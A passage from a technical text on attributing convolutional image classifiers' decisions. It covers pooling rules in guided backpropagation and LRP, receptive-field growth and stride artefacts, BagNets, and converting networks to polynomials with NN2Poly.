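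However, these pictures are not decompositions, because their pixel values don't add up to the neuron's activation. Montavon and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper that the method gives the values no defined meaning beyond forming a pattern that people can interpret.

### Guided backpropagation

A network without max-pooling has no switches. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained such networks, shrinking the grid with convolutions that move two pixels at a time. The deconvolutional method still produced clear patterns for the first three layers, but not for higher ones. The researchers suggest that neurons in higher layers respond to many different patterns, so no single image can represent them unless the method takes some information from a photograph.

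Their solution, guided backpropagation, takes that information from the ReLUs. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the neuron was on. The deconvolutional network ignores whether the neuron was on and passes the signal if it is positive. Guided backpropagation passes the signal only if the neuron was on and the signal is positive.

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
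|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the two-pixel steps in their trained network with 2×2 max-pooling, which gave them switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, but the deconvolutional method failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvolutional method at a disadvantage, so they also tried CaffeNet, which was trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

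### What the switches reveal

Clean pictures are not necessarily informative about the network's decision. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) studies a network with one convolutional layer, a fully connected output layer and random weights. Guided backpropagation approximately copies the input image if there are enough filters, whichever class is chosen, as in the later proof by Zheng and colleagues. The gradient and the deconvolutional method produce random noise.

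Once max-pooling is added, the deconvolutional method also recovers the image. With random weights, a neuron's weighted sum is positive, meaning the neuron is on, about half the time. If the four neurons in a 2×2 window were independent, at least one would be on in 15 cases out of 16. The switch points to the largest of the four, so it nearly always points to a neuron that was on. Without pooling, the deconvolutional method doesn't check whether a neuron was on.

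Nie and colleagues' approximation also requires the reverse, that pooling selects nearly every neuron that was on. This assumption is much less accurate, because on average two neurons in the window are on and pooling selects only one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of exception and suggest they may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolutional pictures.

Their experiments agree with the theory. In an untrained network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat. After the researchers added a max-pooling layer, the deconvolutional method did too, but the gradient still did not. In a trained VGG-16, they compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs. The gradient pictures differed far more between classes than those from either of the other methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly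 so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed significantly, but the other two stayed almost the same.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial because the convolutional layers filter out some parts of the image. The pictures show which parts get through, but they show little about why the network predicted a class. This is a reason for caution with pooling rules in general, because any rule that uses the activations in a window brings information about the photograph into the heat map, and that alone can make the map look convincing.

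### Four ways to divide the same window

In a decomposition, the pooling rule has to divide a known amount of relevance among the inputs in the window. Suppose the window is (4, 3, 1, 0), so the pooled activation is 4, and its relevance is also 4. The table shows four ways to divide this relevance, and the same four for a window with the same maximum but no other activity.

| Rule | (4, 3, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
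|---|---|---|
| winner-take-all | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| proportional | (2, 1.5, 0.5, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| exponential, β = 1 | (2.79, 1.02, 0.14, 0.05) | (3.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07) |
| Shapley value | (2.33, 1.33, 0.33, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |

All four conserve relevance, and none produces negative values. Winner-take-all, which Bach and colleagues used in the original LRP, uses the switches to pass each output's relevance to the input that had the maximum value. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) uses it in a text classifier and notes that gradients pass through max-pooling in the same way during training. For the pooling step, winner-take-all is therefore the same as gradient times input.

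For the Shapley value, we again start from zeros and average over all orders of switching the neurons on. Four neurons have 24 orders, but instead of listing them we can divide the output of 4 into three ranges:

- From 0 to 1, whichever of the neurons with activations 4, 3 and 1 comes first raises the output. Each is first equally often, so each receives 1/3.
- From 1 to 3, only the neurons with activations 4 and 3 can raise the output. They share these 2 units equally, so each receives 1.
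- From 3 to 4, only the largest neuron can raise the output, so it receives the whole unit.

The largest neuron therefore receives 1/3 + 1 + 1 = 2.33, the second 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 and the third 0.33. For n non-negative values sorted from largest to smallest, with $x_{(n+1)} = 0$, the k-th value receives

$$\phi_{(k)} = \sum_{m=k}^{n} \frac{x_{(m)} - x_{(m+1)}}{m}.$$

DeepSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) computes Shapley values for simple parts of a network, including max-pooling, and combines them layer by layer. The reference doesn't have to be zero, and the choice can change the contributions considerably. If the window is (5, 0) and the reference is (0, 5), the maximum is 5 in both, but the Shapley values are 2.5 and −2.5, which reflect the feature's change of position.

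### Where the proportional rule comes from

Montavon and colleagues derived the proportional rule in their 2015 paper as part of deep Taylor decomposition. They describe pooling by a p-norm, which for non-negative activations is

$$x_k = \lVert x \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_j x_j^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1 this is the sum of the window, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. If the layer above uses the z-plus rule, the relevance of the pooled neuron is its activation $x_k$ times a factor $d_k$ that depends mainly on the higher layers. Multiplying and dividing by the sum of the window gives

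$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big)\cdot c_k \cdot d_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{\lVert x \rVert_p}{\lVert x \rVert_1}.$$

The derivation treats both $c_k$ and $d_k$ as constants. The relevance is then a constant times a plain sum, which is zero when the whole window is zero. Expanding at that root gives each neuron $x_j c_k d_k$, or equivalently

$$R_j = \frac{x_j}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}}\,R_k.$$

Montavon and colleagues justify treating the ratio $c_k$ as constant by noting that reordering the neurons or multiplying all their activations by the same number doesn't change it. But it changes when one neuron's activation changes relative to the others. For max-pooling, $c_k$ is 4/8 = 0.5 for activations (4, 3, 1, 0), 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0) and 0.25 for (4, 4, 4, 4), although the maximum is 4 in all three cases.

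We can calculate how much the derivation leaves out. Let S = 8 be the sum of the window and set $d_k = 1$. By the product rule, the slope of the maximum with respect to a neuron is

$$\frac{\partial (S c_k)}{\partial x_j} = c_k + S\,\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

For the neuron with activation 3, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 8 × (−4/64) = −0.5. They cancel, as they should, because a small change to this neuron doesn't affect the maximum. For the largest neuron, both terms are 0.5, which add up to the correct slope of 1. Treating the ratio as constant drops the second term, which is as large in magnitude as the first. With both terms, the slopes are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the result is winner-take-all.

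The proportional rule is therefore exact for sum-pooling, where p = 1 and the ratio is always 1, but its derivation doesn't hold for max-pooling. Other values of p fall between these two cases. For the p-norm itself, gradient times input divides the output in proportion to $x_j^p$. With p = 2, the shares in our window are 16/26, 9/26, 1/26 and 0. As p grows, the largest neuron receives nearly all of the output.

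The digit experiments with deep Taylor decomposition could not have revealed this problem, because both networks used sum-pooling. CaffeNet contains max-pooling, but the researchers judged its heat maps by eye.

### A rule for a soft maximum

The exponential rule has a cleaner derivation, but for a different kind of pooling. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, wanted to explain why a clustering algorithm had assigned a data point to a particular group. In k-means clustering, a point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, so every competing centre must be farther away. They rewrote this comparison as a network whose last layer takes a soft minimum over the competitors. The corresponding soft maximum is

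$$m(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_j e^{\beta x_j},$$

where a larger β brings it closer to the ordinary maximum. If we subtract t from every input, m also falls by exactly t. The function is therefore linear along this direction, and we can follow it to a root without leaving a remainder. Every input changes by the same amount on the way, so the contributions are proportional to the slopes:

$$R_j = \frac{e^{\beta x_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\beta x_{j'}}}\,R_k.$$

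As β approaches zero, the rule divides relevance evenly. With β = 5, it already splits the relevance in our window into (3.97, 0.03, 0.00, 0.00), which is almost winner-take-all.

This rule has several problems when applied to max-pooling in an ordinary ReLU network. With β = 1, the soft maximum of our window is 4.36 rather than 4, and its root is (−0.36, −1.36, −3.36, −4.36), which ReLUs cannot output because the values are negative. The rule also gives some relevance to the last neuron, which is off. Finally, the rule depends on the scale of the activations. For (40, 30, 10, 0), the most active neuron receives more than 99.9% of the relevance, but for (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0) it receives only 30%. Multiplying all the activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would therefore change the explanation without changing the network's output.

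β is part of the clustering model, where it determines how soft the cluster assignments are. In their digit experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues chose β so that the highest assignment probability averaged 0.9, or 0.8 for the simplest model. A max-pooling layer contains no β, so for max-pooling β is only a setting of the explanation method.

Later work on other models uses the same kind of rule. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) rewrites two older types of classifier, support vector machines and k-nearest neighbours, as networks with pooling layers. For support vector machines, it uses a rule in which β controls how concentrated the relevance is. In a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, the k training examples closest to the input vote on its class. With two classes and k = 5, the class whose third-closest example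 is nearer to the input wins, so only two distances decide the result. To make the explanation smoother, the method divides relevance evenly over several examples ranked around the third, including some that did not decide the result.

### Continuity against fidelity

The usual argument for spreading relevance within a window is continuity, meaning that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues measure the lack of it by the largest value of

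$$\frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2},$$

the total change in the contributions divided by the distance between the two inputs. Take the windows (5.01, 5) and (5, 5.01), with the pooled activation as the relevance. Under winner-take-all, 5.01 units of relevance move from one neuron to the other, and the measure is about 709. Under the proportional rule it is about 0.7. Bringing the two windows closer together raises the first number without limit.

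The tutorial demonstrates continuity on max($x_1$, $x_2$), but it first replaces the maximum with a small ReLU network:

$$\tfrac12\max(0, x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0, x_2-x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0, x_1+x_2).$$

At (5, 4), the z-plus rule gives the Shapley values (3, 2) for this network, as it did for the average of the two simpler ReLU formulas. The proportional rule that the same tutorial recommends for pooling layers would give about (2.78, 2.22). Both results vary continuously with the inputs, so we can't choose between the rules by continuity alone.

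There is also a strong argument for winner-take-all. The network passed on only the 4, so small changes to the other values would have had no effect. In this example, the proportional rule gives half the relevance to those discarded values, as if the network averaged its inputs instead of taking the maximum. If the explanation jumps when the winner changes, that is because the network has started using a different neuron.

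However, if we removed the winner, a discarded value would become the output, and the second neuron in our window could have supplied 3 of the 4 units. The Shapley value accounts for this. The proportional rule does so less well because it treats several weak neurons as though their activations added up. In the window (4, 1, 1, 1), the three small neurons together could supply an output of only 1, but the proportional rule gives them 43% of the relevance, compared with 19% under the Shapley value.

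Winner-take-all therefore seems the best choice for explaining what the network computed on one image, provided the reader knows that the map can change abruptly. The Shapley value shows more directly than the other two spreading rules which neurons could have produced the output. The proportional rule is simple and its results are often close to the Shapley values, but its derivation doesn't justify using it for max-pooling.

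### Dividing the activations into two parts

Contextual decomposition measures how much of the output comes from a chosen group of pixels. It splits every activation into a part β due to that group and a part γ due to everything else, and carries both parts forward through the network. This β is unrelated to the β in the exponential rule. Singh and colleagues extended the method to convolutional networks in 2019. Their pooling rule selects the neuron with the largest full activation, β + γ, and keeps both of its parts.

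Suppose our window splits as follows:

$$(4, 3, 1, 0) = \underbrace{(1, 3, 0, 0)}_{\beta} + \underbrace{(3, 0, 1, 0)}_{\gamma}.$$

The first neuron has the larger activation, so max pooling selects its parts, 1 and 3. They add up to the correct output, 4, whereas pooling each part separately would give 3 + 3 = 6. Fixing the selected neuron makes the pooling layer linear, as winner-take-all does in a backward pass.

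The drawback is that the group's contribution depends on which neuron has the largest activation, and the rest of the image affects that. If the chosen pixels were the only source of activation, the second neuron would have the largest activation and the pooled value would be 3. Contextual decomposition gives the group only 1, because the rest of the image changes which neuron is largest. Treating β and γ as two players and calculating their Shapley values would give each of them 2, because each adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second.

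### What researchers use, and how little they have measured

Winner-take-all has remained common. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) calls it the commonly used choice and combines it with a version of the gamma rule in the convolutional layers. With γ = 0, the whole procedure is the same as gradient times input. This would not hold if the pooling layers used a spreading rule.

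*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) uses the proportional rule to make its maps look smoother. Its method, RectGrad, stops signals below a threshold, which tends to make the maps rough. But RectGrad redistributes gradients rather than relevance, and this breaks conservation. In our window, a gradient of 1 becomes (0.5, 0.375, 0.125, 0). Multiplied by the activations, these values add up to 3.25 instead of 4.

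No published experiment seems to have changed only the max-pooling rule in an image classifier and measured the effect on the heat maps. The existing comparisons change several things at once. For example, Kauffmann and colleagues found that their complete method did better at pixel-flipping than squared gradients and gradient times input, but worse than two slower methods that had the advantage of using the same reference point as the test. Neither result isolates the effect of the exponential rule. A direct comparison would be easy to run on VGG-16, which has five max-pooling layers. It should also test whether the maps change with the class, because a smoother map could score better on pixel-flipping just by covering the object.

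### Doing without max-pooling

One can also avoid the problem by choosing a different network. The 2017 tutorial advises users of deep Taylor decomposition to prefer sum-pooling or average pooling to max-pooling, and to train a new network if necessary. The proportional rule is exact for both sum-pooling and average pooling. But explaining a new network doesn't help someone who needs to understand an existing one.

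Springenberg and colleagues showed that a network may not need pooling layers. They tested several versions of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures below are for the largest of their three basic designs, trained without adding altered copies of the images.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| max-pooling | 9.74% |
| no pooling, existing convolutions move in larger steps | 10.19% |
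| an extra convolution in place of each pooling layer | 9.08% |
| an extra convolution before each pooling layer | 9.31% |

The last row is a control showing that most of the improvement over the original network comes from the extra layers rather than from removing the pooling. On ImageNet, a network without max-pooling had an error of 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for a well-known earlier network with about six times as many parameters. The researchers ran only one network on ImageNet and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

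A strided convolution followed by a ReLU needs no special rule, since the rules for weighted sums already cover it. But it mixes all the channels, using weights that can be negative, whereas max-pooling treats each channel separately. Replacing max-pooling this way removes the step of selecting the maximum in each window, but adds another layer of weighted sums and ReLUs to decompose.

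## What stacked convolutions add to the difficulty

A single convolution is a weighted sum at every position, so it is as easy to decompose as a linear model. Stacking convolutions with ReLUs or pooling between them makes decomposition difficult, even with a good rule for decomposing the pooling layers.

### When two filters merge into one

Two convolutions with nothing between them are equivalent to one convolution with a larger filter. For example, in one dimension, the filter (1, −1) gives $x_1 - x_2$ at one position and $x_2 - x_3$ at the next. A second filter, (1, 1), adds these two values to give $x_1 - x_3$, so the merged filter is (1, 0, −1). Similarly, two 3×3 filters merge into one 5×5 filter.

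With a ReLU after the first filter, the output becomes

$$\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_3).$$

For the input (0, 5, 0), the merged filter gives 0, but this function gives 5. We can still merge the filters for one particular input if we first drop the neurons that are off, but the result depends on which neurons those are:

| Neurons that are on | Merged filter |
|---|---|
| both | (1, 0, −1) |
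| only the first | (1, −1, 0) |
| only the second | (0, 1, −1) |
| neither | (0, 0, 0) |

The network applies the same two small filters everywhere, but the merged filter can differ between positions in a single image. With two 3×3 filters and one channel, each output depends on nine intermediate neurons, each of which can be active or inactive, so there could be up to $2^9 = 512$ merged filters. With 64 intermediate channels, the limit is $2^{576}$. Max-pooling between the convolutions has a similar effect, because the neurons it selects change with the input. A bilinear layer, which multiplies the outputs of two convolutions, also prevents merging, but its output is still a polynomial in the pixels.

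### How receptive fields grow

Each further layer also makes a neuron depend on more pixels. If layer l has a filter or pooling window of width $k_l$ that moves in steps of $s_l$ (the stride), the width of a neuron's receptive field is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1.$$

The distance in pixels between neighbouring neurons in the layer below is the product of the earlier strides. For two 3×3 convolutions, 2×2 pooling with a stride of 2, and two more 3×3 convolutions, the widths are as follows.

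| Layer | Distance between its inputs | Added width | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3×3 convolution | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2×2 pooling, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3×3 convolution | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3×3 convolution | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The pooling layer adds only one pixel to the receptive field, but it doubles what every later convolution adds. Large strides at the start have an even stronger effect. AlexNet, the 2012 classifier on which CaffeNet is based, begins with 11×11 filters with a stride of four pixels, followed by 3×3 pooling. After these two layers, a neuron has a receptive field of 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels.

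Neighbouring receptive fields overlap heavily. In the table's last layer, the receptive fields of two adjacent neurons are offset by two pixels and share 12 of their 14 columns. We therefore learn little about which pixels matter from knowing which of the two neurons has the higher relevance.

### Why central pixels receive more

A pixel can affect a neuron along several paths through the layers between them, and pixels near the centre of the receptive field have more paths. Take three stacked filters of width 3 in one dimension. A path moves left, moves right or stays in place at each layer, which gives 3³ = 27 paths from the top neuron to the seven pixels in its receptive field. The number of paths to each pixel is

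$$1,\; 3,\; 6,\; 7,\; 6,\; 3,\; 1.$$

The middle three pixels have 19 of the 27 paths. In two dimensions, the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

If all weights were equal and every neuron were active, a rule that divides relevance evenly at each layer would give the central pixel 49 times as much as a corner pixel, whatever the image showed. Real weights and inactive neurons change these proportions, but a bright spot in the middle of a receptive field can still come partly from the architecture. The concentration increases with depth. With ten such layers in one dimension, the receptive field is 21 pixels wide, but 97% of the paths lead to the middle 11 pixels.

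Pixels at the border of the image also have fewer paths. If the network pads each layer with zeros to keep its size, a pixel in the middle of a long row has 27 paths in total to the neurons three layers up, while the first pixel in the row has 13.

In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) plotted the relevance in the intermediate layers of VGG-16. The maps became fainter toward the input, as the grids grew at each max-pooling layer and the same total relevance was spread over more neurons.

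### One filter, many positions

A convolutional network can apply the same 3×3 filter, which has 27 weights for colour images, at about 50,000 positions in a 224×224 photograph. Decomposing the weights gives one part for this filter, while decomposing the activations gives about 50,000, one for each position.

We can add up a filter's contributions from all positions to get one number, but the total can hide what the filter does. Suppose a filter for vertical edges contributes 5 to the score for "boat" at a mast and −4 at a tree trunk. Its total contribution is 1, which describes neither effect. The filter detects the same pattern in both places, but the layers above combine it with different surroundings, so its effect on the score differs. Removing the filter from the network removes all of its effects at once, so that experiment can't separate them either.

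A fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so it can treat an edge at the top of the image differently from the same edge at the bottom. Even a convolutional layer can respond differently near the border, because part of the filter's window falls outside the image there. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) mentions two independent discoveries that networks can use these border effects to encode where an object is.

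### Grids left by strides

When a filter moves in steps of more than one pixel, some pixels fall under more filter positions than others. For a filter of width 11 with a stride of 4, the number of positions covering each pixel in a row repeats the pattern 3, 3, 3, 2. In two dimensions, these numbers multiply:

| Network | First filter | Stride | Filter positions covering a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
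| CaffeNet | 11×11 | 4 | 4, 6 or 9 |
| GoogleNet | 7×7 | 2 | 9, 12 or 16 |

This explains the grid artefact in the volcano heat maps from deep Taylor decomposition. If each neuron shared its relevance evenly, CaffeNet's most covered pixels would receive 2.25 times as much as its least covered ones, compared with 1.78 times for GoogleNet. The actual rule also uses the weights and pixel values, which changes the contrast but not the grid's spacing.

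Some fine structure in a heat map is not an artefact. In the close-up of the volcano, the relevance lay on both sides of the outline. Montavon and colleagues point out that this makes sense because detecting an edge requires both its light and dark sides.

Blurring the activations before skipping positions can reduce the grid. A blur with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and a stride of 2 gives every position a total weight of 1/2, since the skipped positions receive 1/4 from each side. Leterme and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which Zhang developed to make predictions more stable when an image shifts. On AlexNet it reduced the error from 45.3% to 44.4%, and predictions changed about 36% less often when the image moved by a few pixels. They did not examine heat maps, but the blur is a weighted sum, so it needs no new propagation rule.

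### Reading a filter and its pooling layer together

Although pooling can make convolutional networks harder to decompose, a first-layer filter and the max-pooling after it can sometimes be easier to understand together than separately.

Many first-layer filters in trained networks resemble Gabor wavelets. As stripes move across such a filter, its response rises and falls like a wave, A cos θ, where A is the strength of the stripes and θ is their phase, meaning where the light and dark bars fall. A partner filter with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle responds with A sin θ. The modulus combines the two responses a and b:

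$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} = \sqrt{A^2\cos^2\theta + A^2\sin^2\theta} = A.$$

The phase cancels, so the modulus barely changes when the stripes move slightly. An ordinary network has no such partner filters, but *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) shows that max-pooling can approximate the modulus. If the pooling window contains a crest of the wave, where cos θ = 1, the maximum is A. The window must be large enough to contain a crest but small enough for A to stay almost constant across it.

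A pooling layer takes the maximum over only a few positions, typically a 3×3 grid, so it can miss the crest. Suppose the positions are four pixels apart, as in AlexNet, and the phase changes by 30 degrees per pixel horizontally and 10 degrees vertically. The nine phases are then evenly spaced 40 degrees apart, so one is always within 20 degrees of a crest, and the maximum is at least 94% of A. But if the stripes are vertical and repeat every four pixels, all nine positions have the same phase, and the maximum can be anything from −A to A. Leterme and colleagues' formula gives a typical error of 2.7% of the modulus in the first case and 122% in the second.

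In a test on 50,000 greyscale photographs with a fixed set of wavelet filters, the maximum and the modulus differed most at the predicted frequencies. Max-pooling was also less stable at those frequencies when the image moved by one pixel, while the modulus stayed nearly unchanged for all the filters. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the mathematical bound relies on an unproved conjecture about how closely the approximation holds.

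The result covers only part of a real network. Leterme and colleagues counted 26 suitable filters out of 64 in AlexNet's first layer and 22 out of 64 in ResNet-34's. Even these don't fit the theory perfectly, because on average only 67% and 76% of their energy lies in the required frequency range. The argument also assumes that a filter has the same shape in all three colour channels, because summing over channels and taking a maximum can give different results depending on the order. Leterme and colleagues leave deeper layers to future work.

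Where the approximation holds, the position of the winner mostly records the phase of the stripes. Winner-take-all passes all the relevance to one of the nine positions, and a small shift of the stripes can move it to another, even though the pooled value hardly changes. We learn more by treating the filter and the pooling layer as one unit that measures how strongly stripes of a certain orientation and spacing are present in an area. The square of the modulus A is a² + b², the same kind of quadratic function that Berkes and Wiskott used to model complex cells. The modulus is also easier to divide than a maximum, because gradient times input gives the two filters a²/A and b²/A, which add up to A and change smoothly with the image.

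In their work on twin models, Leterme and colleagues replaced max-pooling with the modulus for 32 of the 64 first-layer filters in an AlexNet variant and 24 of the 64 in a ResNet-34 variant. They fixed these filters to be wavelets in both the original and the modified versions. The error fell from 44.9% to 44.3% in the first network and from 27.4% to 27.2% in the second, and predictions changed less often when the image moved. The modulus can therefore replace max-pooling here without reducing accuracy. But they trained the networks with the modulus, so this doesn't show that max-pooling in an existing network computes the modulus.

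### Convolutions with larger strides

Someone free to choose the architecture can avoid max-pooling by using the all-convolutional network of Springenberg and colleagues. They considered three ways pooling might help a classifier: it could make the representation less sensitive to small changes, let higher layers cover more of the image, or make training easier by keeping the channels separate. They guessed that only the larger coverage was essential, and a convolution with a stride of 2 also provides that.

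The simplest version removes the pooling layer and increases the stride of the convolution before it. This is the same as using a pooling layer that always keeps the top-left value of its window. Such a layer is trivial to decompose because its weights never change, but it discards the other values whatever they are. This change raised the CIFAR-10 error for the two smaller designs too, from 12.47% to 13.46% and from 10.20% to 10.98%.

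Networks that replaced pooling with an extra convolution again did about as well as the control networks, which kept max-pooling. Springenberg and colleagues warn that they trained every network on the same schedule, which may have suited some better than others.

However, an extra convolution with the same window and stride as the pooling layer does not change the size of the receptive fields. The overlap, the changing merged filters and the grid patterns all remain.

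### Averaging class scores over positions

The same networks make the last step of a decomposition easier because they end with global average pooling instead of fully connected layers. They compute a score for each class at every position of a 6×6 grid, then average each class's scores over the grid. When Springenberg and colleagues tried fully connected layers, which are less transparent, accuracy was 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower.

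In the usual form of this design, the network averages each channel and then applies a linear classifier. If $a_k(p)$ is the activation of channel k at position p, $w_{kc}$ is its weight for class c, and N is the number of positions, the score without its bias is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_p a_k(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \underbrace{\sum_k w_{kc}\, a_k(p)}_{M_c(p)}.$$

The values $M_c(p)$ form a class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015. For example, if a 2×2 grid has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) in one channel and (0, 2, 0, 2) in another, with weights of 2 and −1, the map is (8, −2, 0, −2), which averages to 1. Averaging each channel first also gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Weighting and averaging are both linear, so their order doesn't matter and the split by position is exact.

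It is exact only for positions in the last feature map, though, and each of those depends on a large part of the image. In the largest design of Springenberg and colleagues, the formula for receptive fields gives a width of 27 pixels on images 32 pixels wide, so one position can depend on up to 71% of the image. Software usually enlarges the map and lays it over the photograph, so each value appears to belong to the pixels beneath it. This is often a reasonable guide to location, because pixels near the center of a receptive field have more paths to the position, but the network doesn't guarantee it.

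### Scores from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) removes this uncertainty by keeping the receptive fields small. Its BagNets are versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, that use 1×1 convolutions in place of most of the 3×3 ones. A 1×1 convolution doesn't enlarge the receptive field, so each position in the last layer depends on a patch of only 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages these scores, so the image's score for a class is an exact sum of contributions from known patches.

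BagNets lose more accuracy with smaller patches. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with 33×33 patches, and for 80.5% with 17×17 patches, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-34 trained by Leterme and colleagues reached 90.8%. BagNets also process only about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the grid less.

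The decomposition revealed some unexpected evidence. The patches that counted most towards "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold up their catch. Text on a cover was strong evidence for "book jacket", so the network misclassified some T-shirts and websites as book jackets. This evidence is easier to trust than an ordinary heat map, because no pixel outside a patch can affect that patch's score.

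However, a BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge note that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. A BagNet's output splits into patch scores, but a deep network with many ReLUs still computes each score from the 1,089 pixels of a 33×33 patch. Small patches also don't guarantee that the output can be split this way. An earlier design by Oyallon and colleagues computed features from 14×14 regions but combined them with a nonlinear classifier, so its output was not a sum of terms for the regions.

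To test whether ordinary networks also add up local evidence, Brendel and Bethge masked separate squares covering about a quarter of each image. They compared the effect of masking all the squares at once with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In a BagNet the two are equal if the squares are far enough apart. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more. An additive split by patches therefore seems to approximate VGG-16 fairly well, but is less accurate for those deeper networks.

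They also used BagNet heat maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. After they masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8×8 pixels, the average probability of the originally predicted class was:

| Source of the ranking | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 17×17 patches | 0.151 | 0.263 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 |
| integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 |
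| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.326 | 0.545 |
| gradient | 0.369 | 0.528 |

A lower number means that the ranking was better at identifying important squares. The BagNet's maps scored best on both networks, although they contain no information about the network under test. This suggests that the networks rely on similar image regions. It also shows that a heat map can score well on a masking test without describing the computation of the network it is supposed to explain.

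## Rewriting the network as a polynomial or splitting its weights

A heat map describes a network's response to one image. A formula for the whole network would cover many inputs, and polynomials are a natural choice because their coefficients are easy to read. In $4x_1 - 3x_2x_3$, $x_1$ contributes on its own, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ contribute only through their product. Most trained networks are not polynomials, so researchers must either approximate them with polynomials or build networks from polynomial layers. Another approach is to split the weights into parts without changing the function the network computes.

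### Substituting one polynomial into the next

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) converts a trained, fully connected network into a polynomial, working forward from the inputs. The weighted sum u of a first-layer neuron is a polynomial of degree 1. NN2Poly replaces the activation function with its Taylor expansion around zero, cut off at some order, which makes the neuron's output a polynomial of higher degree. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these polynomials, which is also a polynomial, so the same step works in every later layer.

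Take a neuron with $u = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the hyperbolic tangent as its activation function. To order 3, tanh(u) ≈ u − u³/3, and multiplying out the cube gives

$$h \approx 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - \tfrac{1}{24}\left(x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3\right).$$

The coefficient of $x_1^2x_2$ is −1/8. If a second-layer neuron receives h with a weight of 1, expanding h − h³/3 in terms of u gives u − ⅔u³ plus terms of degree 5 to 9. This doubles the coefficient of $x_1^2x_2$ to −1/4.

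Collecting the coefficients takes most of the work. A term in $x_1^2x_2x_3$ can come from multiplying $x_1^2$ by $x_2x_3$, or $x_1$ by $x_1x_2x_3$, and so on. There are 11 such combinations, counting the term on its own. Terms with the same pattern of exponents, such as $x_3^2x_2x_5$, have matching combinations, so Morala and colleagues list the combinations once for each pattern and reuse them.

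The degree also multiplies from layer to layer. Expansions of order 3 in four hidden layers give a polynomial of degree 3⁴ = 81. The researchers therefore drop all terms above a chosen degree, usually 3, at every layer. They expect this to reduce accuracy only slightly when the relationships in the data are simple, because the coefficients of the dropped terms should then be close to zero.

### Why the weights need a constraint

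The expansion is accurate only near zero. At u = 1, the order-7 expansion of the hyperbolic tangent gives 0.75, close to the true value of 0.76. At u = 2 it gives −3.3 instead of 0.96, and adding more terms makes the error larger, because the series converges only for |u| < π/2. An error in one layer also carries into the polynomials for all later layers.

Morala and colleagues prevent this during training. They scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and require the absolute values of each hidden neuron's weights, including its bias, to add up to 1. Then

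$$|u| = \Big|\sum_i w_i x_i\Big| \le \sum_i |w_i|\,|x_i| \le \sum_i |w_i| = 1.$$

The hyperbolic tangent maps the range from −1 to 1 into itself, so the inputs to the next layer satisfy the same condition. A linear output layer needs no constraint, because it has no activation function to expand.

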